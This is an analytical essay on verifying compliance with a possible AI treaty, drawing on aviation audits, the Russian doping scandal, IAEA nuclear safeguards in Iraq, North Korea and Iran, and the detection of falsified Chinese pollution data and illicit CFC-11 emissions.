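Thailand came under pressure from both ICAO and foreign regulators. ICAO auditors found in early 2015 that Thai officials had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO declared a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

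Thailand had a military government at the time. ICAO and the FAA asked it only to show that it could supervise airlines, not to become a democracy or give its regulator constitutional protection. The pressure also worked on Mexico, a democracy. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, though their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

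Penalties of this sort encourage companies to lobby for better regulation. An airline that loses a route to Los Angeles has good reason to demand more inspectors from its own government. AI developers might do the same if they lost foreign customers or access to chips because their regulator was weak.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, applies pressure more gently. States on its "grey list" have agreed to fix weaknesses in their financial controls by set dates, and FATF (2026) does not ask for extra checks on customers from those states. But many banks become more cautious anyway, so the listing can be expensive for the states.

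Mexico's and Thailand's aviation authorities fell short because they lacked staff, money or adequate laws, not because their governments wanted unsafe airlines. Market pressure gave them a reason to catch up. A government that had ordered a secret training run would be breaking the treaty on purpose, and might respond to the same pressure by hiding the run better.

### Russia and the anti-doping system

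International sport has already dealt with a government of that kind. The World Anti-Doping Code, which most international sports follow, relies on national agencies to test athletes. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) monitors these agencies and accredits the laboratories that analyse the samples. Since 2015 the Code has required national agencies to make operational decisions independently. The 2021 version specifies that they must be independent of sport and government, and bars sports ministry officials from taking part in those decisions.

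Russia had a national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, and an accredited laboratory in Moscow. From at least 2011 to 2015, the sports ministry decided which athletes to protect, according to Richard McLaren, the Canadian lawyer who investigated for WADA. When a first analysis suggested doping, the laboratory told the ministry, and a deputy minister replied "save" or "quarantine". If he wrote "save", the laboratory reported the sample as clean.

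This method was too risky at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi because foreign experts were working in the laboratory. Instead, staff passed protected athletes' urine through a hole in the wall at night. Officers of the security service, the FSB, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. The staff replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had given months earlier, and the foreign experts then watched the swapped samples being properly analysed.

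In 2013 WADA threatened to suspend the Moscow laboratory's accreditation because its results were unreliable. But WADA treated this as a quality problem and let the laboratory continue on the condition that it improved. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was in fact a highly skilled chemist whose team had helped make steroid tests more sensitive. He used the same knowledge to design a mixture of steroids that would be hard to detect.

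Whistleblowers exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for RUSADA, began writing to WADA in 2010. WADA lacked the power to investigate at the time, and eventually put him in touch with a German journalist. Stepanov and his wife Yulia, a runner who had doped, told their story in a television documentary in December 2014. WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to preserve its samples, but Rodchenkov destroyed 1,417 of them before WADA's team arrived. He later fled to the United States and described the Sochi operation to the New York Times in May 2016.

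McLaren had forensic evidence to support Rodchenkov's account. Experts found scratches inside the caps of stored bottles and could reproduce them by forcing bottles open. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, because the staff had adjusted the clean urine to match the original. Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. This evidence survived because the bottles were in storage in Switzerland, beyond the Russian government's control.

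### The altered laboratory data

WADA suspended RUSADA's status in 2015 and restored it in September 2018, on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019. They already had a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower, and comparing the two showed that someone had deleted evidence of positive tests. Someone had also inserted fake messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. Much of this had happened in the weeks before the handover.

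By then RUSADA had a new director, Yuri Ganus, and foreign experts were helping to rebuild it. It did not control the laboratory's data, which Russian criminal investigators held. Ganus publicly condemned the changes to the data. In August 2020 the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees, which had founded RUSADA, dismissed him. They cited financial irregularities, which he denied. An audit of RUSADA alone might well have found a much better regulator without detecting that the state was falsifying the laboratory's data.

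In December 2019 WADA imposed four years of penalties on Russia, including a ban on its flag and anthem at major events. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved this to two years. Russian athletes without a doping violation could still compete, and at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 they won 71 medals under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee. The penalty was mild for tampering with evidence, but a total ban would have punished many innocent athletes. Treaty members would face a similar difficulty with a trade ban on a whole country's AI industry.

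Proof that a state ran a scheme may also not be enough to prove that a particular person took part. In 2018 the same court cleared 28 of 39 Russian athletes whom the International Olympic Committee had punished over Sochi, because there was too little evidence against each of them. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting members act against a state without first proving which company or official was responsible.

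WADA's dealings with China show that suspicion can persist without proof of a scheme. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's public security ministry found traces of it in a hotel kitchen, the national anti-doping agency blamed contamination, and WADA decided it had no grounds to appeal. When journalists revealed this in 2024, American officials accused WADA of leniency, and the United States withheld its annual contribution. A Swiss former prosecutor found WADA's decision reasonable. But WADA had been unable to inspect the kitchen, so it could offer critics little beyond the Chinese account.

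### What an auditor can observe

An audit of an AI regulator would be good at finding weaknesses in an honest government's agency, but much less likely to catch a capable agency that had been ordered to lie.

| Evidence | What an auditor can establish | How a government could still conceal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Whether the regulator has the powers it needs | By overriding the law with a secret order |
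| Staff | Whether there are enough qualified people | By keeping them away from certain sites |
| Procedures | Whether inspectors follow them in declared facilities | By leaving a facility undeclared |
| Sampled cases | Whether the records support a decision | By falsifying the records, or never opening a file |

Auditors can make falsification harder by choosing the cases themselves, at short notice, and comparing the regulator's files with evidence held elsewhere. WADA used the bottles in Switzerland and the whistleblower's database for this comparison. AI auditors might use a chip manufacturer's sales records or power readings that go straight to an international body. The IAEA similarly both assesses how well a state accounts for its nuclear material and measures some of that material itself.

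Defence would remain the hardest area even for an auditor with wide powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out military and security rules because governments often do not publish them, and outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. Auditors could not even score the first critical element, legislation, unless defence ministries showed them classified documents.

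### Does AI produce enough visible failures?

Aviation audits are easier to trust because crashes provide a separate test of them. Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal, according to ICAO. Governments can rarely hide an airliner crash, and the countries where the aircraft was built and registered have a right to take part in the investigation. In December 2024 an airliner overran a runway in South Korea, a state with excellent audit scores, and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people. The country's regulators had to explain why the structure was there.

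A good safety record is more informative when it covers many flights. At the 2025 world rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures, a country with a million departures a year would have about an 11 per cent chance of a year without accidents, assuming accidents happen independently. If poor oversight doubled the rate, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent, so an accident-free year is about nine times as likely under the better authority.

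AI has far fewer events to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's developers carry out ten large training runs a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible accident under a good regulator and a 10 per cent chance under a bad one. The chance of a year without a visible accident would be about 60 per cent under the good regulator and 35 per cent under the bad one. With so few runs, such a year would be only weak evidence of good regulation. Accident investigations would also miss any hidden run that worked as intended.

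Because an AI regulator would license few large training runs, auditors could examine all of them, whereas ICAO can only sample an aviation authority's work. Auditors could also test every publicly released model, and any dangerous ability they found that the regulator had missed would count against the regulator. These tests would not cover models that a company or army used only internally.

Auditors could also plant problems for the regulator to find. WADA sends laboratories samples whose contents it already knows, and disguises some of them as ordinary athletes' samples. An AI auditor could give each safety institute a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the institute discovered it. This would be a good test of competence but a poor test of honesty, because there are so few advanced models that an institute could probably guess which one came from the auditors and report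 truthfully only on that one.

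## Nuclear safeguards: international inspection of state accounts

The IAEA continually collects its own evidence, whereas investigators could prove Russia's doping scheme because some of the evidence happened to be stored in Switzerland. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors then measure some of the material themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires such an agreement from every member without nuclear weapons, while China and the other recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

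### How the accounts work

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. A state first divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", which are plants or parts of plants where staff can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves.

The state then sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material covered by the agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month. Operators also periodically stop to measure all the material physically present, and the state reports the result within 30 days.

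Suppose an area starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should show 1,050 kg. If the staff find only 1,047 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore has to state both the missing amount and how accurate that figure is.

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records. They take measurements, check that the instruments are calibrated, and collect duplicate samples for analysis elsewhere. Seals and cameras can show that nobody has touched a store since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure it again. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' to a week's notice, though they may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest.

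An AI treaty could use similar accounts for chips. A data centre's stock should equal what it had before, plus what it bought, minus what it sold or scrapped. Chips would be easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes. But a count would not show what the chips had been computing. The method also fails for trained models, because a model can be copied without removing the original.

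### How much, and how soon

Safeguards aim at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 defines neither term. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA left the definitions to an advisory group of technical experts, who worked on them for several years.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA tries to detect a diversion sooner when the material needs less work before it can be used in a weapon. Its goal is one month for material that is almost ready, three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

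These targets are hard to meet at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA has to compensate with cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

For AI, the quantity and the time limit would depend on each other. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, about 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but about 800 could do it in a year. A treaty that set the significant quantity at 10,000 chips would miss a developer that ran 800 for a year. The figure would also have to fall as training methods improved, whereas the IAEA has used 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s.

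### Independence from the plant, not from the government

The IAEA's limits on routine inspection vary by type of plant and the amount of nuclear material it handles. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection of a reactor to one sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 inspector-days. For a plant that handles more than 5 kg of plutonium a year, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater, but the limit is never below 450. A plant with 400 kg would face at most 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 kg at most 1,200.

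Within these limits, the amount of inspection depends partly on how good the state's accounting system is. The IAEA considers whether reports arrive promptly, whether they agree with its own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. It therefore judges technical competence by results that outsiders can check. IAEA guidance for national authorities also calls the effectiveness of the national system an important factor in planning safeguards.

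As one of these criteria, INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to consider how far a plant's operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system. In other words, the people who check the accounts should not be the people who run the plant, because an operator might hide a loss to avoid trouble.

Nuclear safeguards do not require the accounting authority to be independent of the government. The authority and the plant may both report to the same minister, and the president may be able to dismiss the head of either. China could create an AI accounting office that met this standard without changing the Party's role. The United States could create one whose director the president could dismiss at will, which would avoid the problem that *Trump v. Slaughter* has created for independent commissions.

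A government that wanted to cheat could earn lighter inspection by keeping perfect accounts of everything it declared. The safeguards system limits this risk because a good national authority can reduce the number of inspections but cannot end them. An AI treaty could do the same by requiring a minimum number of unannounced visits regardless of a country's record.

Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil, two former rivals, have also inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint accounting agency. The IAEA then checks the results. Each country learns about the other's industry directly, and neither has had to change how its own government works. A similar arrangement might suit two AI powers that distrusted an international body almost as much as they distrusted each other, but Argentina and Brazil had already stopped competing for nuclear weapons when they set up the agency.

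### How many items inspectors check

A store may contain thousands of sealed containers, too many to open on every visit, so inspectors check a random sample. If they check n containers out of N, each false one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d false containers escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors decide what risk of this they will accept, call it b, and solve for the sample size:

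n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For 1,000 containers, ten of them false, and an accepted 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, the IAEA's formula gives a sample size of 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 259. The exact calculation gives 258. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula never overestimates the required sample by more than three containers in cases relevant to safeguards.

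The significant quantity determines how many containers a state must falsify. If each container holds 2.5 kg of uranium-235, the state must empty ten to obtain 25 kg. It could instead take a little from many containers, which makes each theft harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one.

| How a state takes 25 kg | False containers | Sample needed | What the check has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
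| Empties 10 containers | 10 | 259 | Confirm that the material is there |
| Takes 10 per cent from each of 100 | 100 | 30 | Weigh the container or measure its radiation |
| Takes 2 per cent from each of 500 | 500 | 6 | Analyse a sample in a laboratory |

Nuclear Engineering International gives the typical uncertainty of radiation measurements as 1 to 10 per cent, and of laboratory analysis as 0.1 to 1 per cent. Laboratory analysis is slower and more expensive, but inspectors need it for only a few containers. The table assumes that checks detect every false container in the sample, and that every container holds the same amount. In practice the amounts vary, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* explains that this makes the number of false containers uncertain, and therefore the sample size too.

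The same formula suggests that inspectors could check a chip register with a small sample. Suppose a country declares 100,000 H100s, but 800 of them are somewhere else. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, inspectors would need to look for only about 374, chosen at random from the list. Checking that each sampled chip is genuine and in the right place is a separate technical problem.

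Sampling works much less well for finding a single forbidden training run than for finding cheating that leaves many traces. If one data centre out of 1,000 is breaking the rules, inspectors have to check 950 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Under a treaty, inspectors would need another basis for choosing which data centres to visit, such as unusual power use or a tip from a whistleblower.

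### Iraq before 1991

Random sampling also assumes that the list is complete. A site that isn't on the list can't be selected, even if inspectors check every declared item.

Material accounting can still help if the secret site takes its uranium from a declared plant, because the plant's books will show a loss. But a state may be able to supply the site from its own mines. Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 do not cover mining or ore processing, and the declared plants' accounts would still balance.

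Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, mainly with large electromagnets, at sites including Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and accounting records, so the inspectors had no right to enter neighboring buildings there.

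The IAEA learned the extent of Iraq's programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider powers than an ordinary safeguards agreement, but Iraq still tried to hide the equipment. That June, soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy carrying parts of the enrichment machines.

Iraq also planned to misuse declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before the IAEA could react. Inspectors accounted for all the fuel in November because Iraq had not yet started to remove it. The war then stopped the project. An accurate inspection that finds nothing missing can therefore give little warning of a planned diversion.

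International inspection clearly failed in Iraq, where other countries missed a large weapons programme despite having a treaty, a trained inspectorate and accurate accounts. The independent-regulator design would have done no better, because an independent Iraqi regulator would have been impossible under Saddam Hussein.

### North Korea's declaration

North Korea made a different mistake by giving inspectors a false account of something they could measure. In May 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium, the equipment and the waste. Plutonium contains an isotope that slowly turns into americium, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified it. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and might have had far more than it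 declared.

American satellite photographs then pointed to two sites that probably held waste from the undeclared work. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows when the information from a state and from routine inspections is inadequate. A special inspection of a new location needs the state's agreement, but the IAEA's board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to act without delay. The board did so, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

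The inspections succeeded at detection. Within a year of North Korea's declaration, and without help from any independent official inside the country, foreign inspectors had shown that its very secretive government was probably lying. But they could not find out how much plutonium it had. After a decade of negotiations and a second withdrawal in 2003, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

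An AI inspector would have less physical evidence than a nuclear inspector. Plutonium carries physical evidence of when it was processed, which a government can't alter. Computer logs are much easier to rewrite, so an AI treaty would have to collect evidence as the work happened or store copies of it abroad. A refusal to admit inspectors would be just as serious a problem for AI, and a right to conduct challenge inspections would not solve it if a party preferred to leave the treaty.

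### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to Iraq and North Korea with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. It covers much more of a state's nuclear industry than the material in the accounts. States must report on uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, relevant research, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also take samples of dust, water or soil to look for traces of undeclared work.

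An inspector at Tuwaitha with these powers could have asked to see the buildings next door. Finding Tarmiya would have been harder, because someone would first have had to suspect it. The IAEA now compares what a state reports with inspection results, satellite images, trade data, published research and information from other governments. If a state has declared no enrichment plant but its factories have made thousands of parts for enrichment machines, the IAEA has reason to ask what the parts are for.

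AI inspectors would benefit from the same approach. If a country bought enough transformers and cooling equipment for 50 large data centres but declared only 40, inspectors would know that its list was probably incomplete, even if they did not know where the missing data centres were.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so although about 140 states have brought it into force, a state with something to hide can decline it. The older system also has gaps. Many countries with little or no nuclear material signed a "small quantities protocol". The original version suspends both their duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, and the IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw conclusions about them. If an AI treaty exempted small countries with few chips, the exemption would have to end as soon as construction of a huge data centre began, because a foreign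 company can build one in a small country within a couple of years.

Military use would be a bigger gap. INFCIRC/153 allows a state to remove nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military purpose, such as fueling submarines. The state has to tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but it doesn't have to reveal classified information about its use. This exception rarely matters because few countries have nuclear submarines, but most large armies will want AI, so a similar exception in an AI treaty could cover a large share of the world's chips.

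### Iran's missing access

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, but it kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002. It later applied the Additional Protocol for two periods without ratifying it. When it stopped in February 2021, inspectors lost the access the protocol had given them to a programme they knew well.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at several undeclared locations, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly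 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

On 30 July the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that any diversion of highly enriched uranium should be detected within one month, and that verification was overdue. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. In January 2026, Tabnak reports, the IAEA warned that without information and access it could not rule out diversion. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a new war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

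Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called for "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return. No date has been announced for their return.

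The uncertainty is large. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further before making a weapon. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that this estimate is too old to describe today's stock, and that a failure to verify is not proof of diversion. The Isfahan plant is a more basic problem. Reuters reports that Iran has declared it, but that the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

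Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Satellites can probably show whether builders are at work on a site, but not whether a few dozen metal cylinders of uranium are still in a tunnel. An AI treaty would face a similar limit if inspectors had to leave, because satellites might show that a data centre was still using power but not what it was computing.

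Other governments know that they have lost track of Iran's uranium and roughly when that happened. If they had relied on an Iranian regulator, it might have kept filing reports on time without revealing that the uranium was unaccounted for.

The attacks also give governments a new reason to refuse inspection. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the way for the bombing, although Israel and the United States have their own intelligence on Iran. A government might fear that a register of the most important AI data centres could be used as a list of targets. An AI treaty might therefore need a promise not to attack declared sites and strict limits on who could see the register. INFCIRC/153 already requires the IAEA to protect confidential information, but an inspectorate cannot prevent an air attack.

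### Which of the IAEA's tools suit AI?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. They fall into three groups, depending on whether the information comes from the state, the IAEA's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and other governments. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent that could apply to model development or computing hardware, and considers how technically difficult that equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want to adopt it, and how soon it could start.

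Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and these have no direct use for AI, because a chip gives off no radiation that would reveal its purpose. Tools for collecting and comparing information transfer more easily. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates their feasibility as high, medium and low:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear activities | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
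| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then correct the tags and discard items they don't need. Krawec rates the approach highly because researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any company or government.

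The voluntary reports include trade data and shipments too small for the compulsory rules, and states can send them more than once a year. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, so voluntary reporting would extend an existing practice. But developers would have to agree to it, and Krawec suggests the threat of legislation might persuade them.

The hardware list gets a low rating because no international body exists that could demand it. The rating is fair for the near term, but it should not discourage treaty drafters, because a treaty could create that body. The list is also the closest of the three to the accounts that nuclear safeguards depend on.

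The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily people could adopt each tool, not how well it would detect cheating. Ranking the tools by detection might well reverse the order. A government hiding a training run would not publish anything about it or volunteer a report, but a false hardware list would give inspectors a specific claim to disprove.

The public database would become much more useful once such lists existed. A news story about a new data centre proves little by itself, because building one is legal, but it would be a reason to send inspectors if the country's official list left that data centre out. Krawec similarly recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside inspections so that each can be compared with the others.

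## Measuring pollution when official reports are false

Anyone with the right instrument can measure a factory's smoke and gases from downwind, whereas an IAEA inspector has to enter a plant to measure its uranium. In China, automatic monitors showed that many cities had been under-reporting their air pollution. Air-sampling stations in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan later showed that somebody was making CFC-11, a gas that every country had agreed to stop producing. Neither discovery depended on a regulator that was independent of its government.

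### Why Chinese cities under-reported

The Communist Party promotes local officials partly on whether they meet targets from above. These targets were once mainly for economic growth, but from the mid-2000s Beijing gave more weight to pollution. One popular measure was a city's number of "blue sky days", days when its air pollution index was 100 or lower. For PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, this meant a daily average of at most 150 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). A mayor could get more blue sky days by closing factories, which would reduce jobs and tax revenue, or by having the city underreport its pollution.

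The second option was easy because the city's environmental bureau collected the readings, and the city government controlled its budget. Researchers had noticed that some cities reported suspiciously many days just below 100 and very few just above it. Real pollution varies with weather and traffic, which would not cause such a sharp drop at 100.

Between late 2012 and 2014 the central government switched cities to automatic monitoring in several waves. The new stations sent their readings straight to a national centre in Beijing, so city staff could no longer edit the figures first. The centre published the readings online within the hour.

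### The jump on the day of the switch

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the different switching dates to estimate how much pollution cities had been hiding. They searched news reports for the exact date each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, made the switch. They compared the PM10 levels reported just before and just after that date, a method called regression discontinuity. A recession or a new pollution rule may change pollution levels over several months, but it is unlikely to change them on the day a city installs new monitors, and even less likely to do so in many cities.

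When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The average increase across cities was 28.2 µg/m³, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Under-reporting of that size could allow a day with 170 µg/m³ to be recorded as about 142 and counted as a blue sky day.

Greenstone and colleagues also had to rule out a real rise in pollution. They used satellite measurements of the sunlight blocked by particles above a city. Humidity and the height of the particles affect these measurements, so they are an imperfect guide to pollution at street level, but city officials cannot alter them. The satellite data showed no matching jump.

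Deliberate falsification is the most likely explanation for much of the increase, given the missing days just above 100 and the differences between cities. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, whereas a fault common to all the old instruments should have affected most cities similarly. Worn-out equipment or careless staff could also have caused an increase, but honest mistakes should make some readings too high.

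The method was much better at showing that cheating was widespread than at identifying who had cheated. More than 70 per cent of cities had a positive estimate, but the estimate was statistically significant in only 33. Daily pollution varies so much that chance could explain a jump in any one city. A treaty body with similar evidence could say that a country's reports were too low overall, but it might struggle to prove which data centres' reports were false.

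The false readings also harmed residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, so people had probably been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official numbers.

### Cotton in the sampler

Automatic transmission protected the readings after the instrument recorded them, but officials could still interfere with the air entering it. In early 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an, a city in north-western China, got into monitoring stations and stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers. The national centre noticed that one station's readings were unusually low and sent someone to look. A court jailed several of the officials in 2017.

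By the end of 2016 the central government had taken over the national stations from the cities and hired contractors to run them, but tampering continued. The head of the environmental bureau in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, also went to prison for having people block the samplers or spray them with water. They interfered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018.

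Some local governments cleaned only the air around the monitors and left the instruments alone. In January 2018, a water cannon in Shizuishan, a city in Ningxia, sprayed the building that housed a monitoring station so heavily that it became coated in ice. An accurate monitor can therefore misrepresent the air quality of a city. Under an AI treaty, an accurate power meter would similarly fail to record electricity supplied through a second cable that bypassed it.

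Beijing also sent central environmental inspection teams to check in person. They began in Hebei, the province around the capital, at the start of 2016 and visited every mainland province within two years. The teams reported to the national leadership, stayed about a month at a time and took complaints from the public. They could find things that air monitors could not detect, such as a factory still running after a city claimed to have closed it. The government disciplined about 18,000 officials as a result of this first round.

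Some local governments shut down whole industries, including companies that had broken no rules, shortly before the inspectors visited, and let them reopen afterwards. But a city government could not cut the inspectors' budget or dismiss them, and it knew they might come back.

A similar system could help Beijing catch a province that was shielding an AI company. But China's monitors and inspectors worked for the central government, which wanted to know what its own officials were doing and could punish them. The Chinese example does not show that foreign inspectors could police the central government itself. They would need its permission to install instruments, and if they caught it cheating, no higher authority could put the culprits on trial.

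In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof without asking China's permission. It published hourly readings of PM2.5, the finest and most harmful particles, which the city did not then publish. In June 2012 a Chinese vice minister told foreign embassies to stop. The Americans refused, and China began publishing its own PM2.5 readings. But monitors on a few diplomatic buildings could not cover the whole country, and the US State Department stopped publishing its embassies' readings in March 2025, citing its budget. Outside monitoring can end because of politics in the country that does the monitoring.

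### How scientists noticed the missing CFC-11

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each party reports its own production to a UN secretariat, and the treaty has no inspectors. Production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam and refrigeration, was supposed to end by 2010, and countries had reported producing almost none since 2006.

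Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of CFC-11 without knowing where any factory is. Sunlight slowly destroys the gas high in the atmosphere, and a molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average. In the decade after 2002 the concentration was roughly 245 parts per trillion, so about 245 ÷ 57.5, or 4.3 parts, should have disappeared each year. Measurements showed a fall of only 2.1 parts a year, so emissions were replacing about 2.2. One part per trillion across the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so emissions must have been a little over 50,000 tonnes a year. Most of this came from old foam and equipment, which leak for decades.

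These leaks should have shrunk over time, making the concentration fall faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall instead slowed by about half after 2012. Using a model, they estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

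Part of the slowdown had a natural cause. Changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere can alter how quickly the gas breaks down, and simulations suggested that the increase in emissions might be up to 50 per cent smaller than the simple model implied. But the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by half. Most industry is in the north, and its gases take about a year to spread south, so a wider gap suggests new northern emissions. None of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced the wider gap.

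Secret production was the most likely explanation for the measurements. Demolishing old buildings also releases the gas from foam, but for this to explain the measurements, the share of the gas leaking from old products each year would have had to double over 15 years. Emissions in the United States, where much of the oldest foam should be, were also falling.

Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave the first clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. Autumn winds carry polluted air there from Asia. Since 2009, levels of several industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had tended to rise and fall together in the observatory's air samples. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

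### Tracing the gas to eastern China

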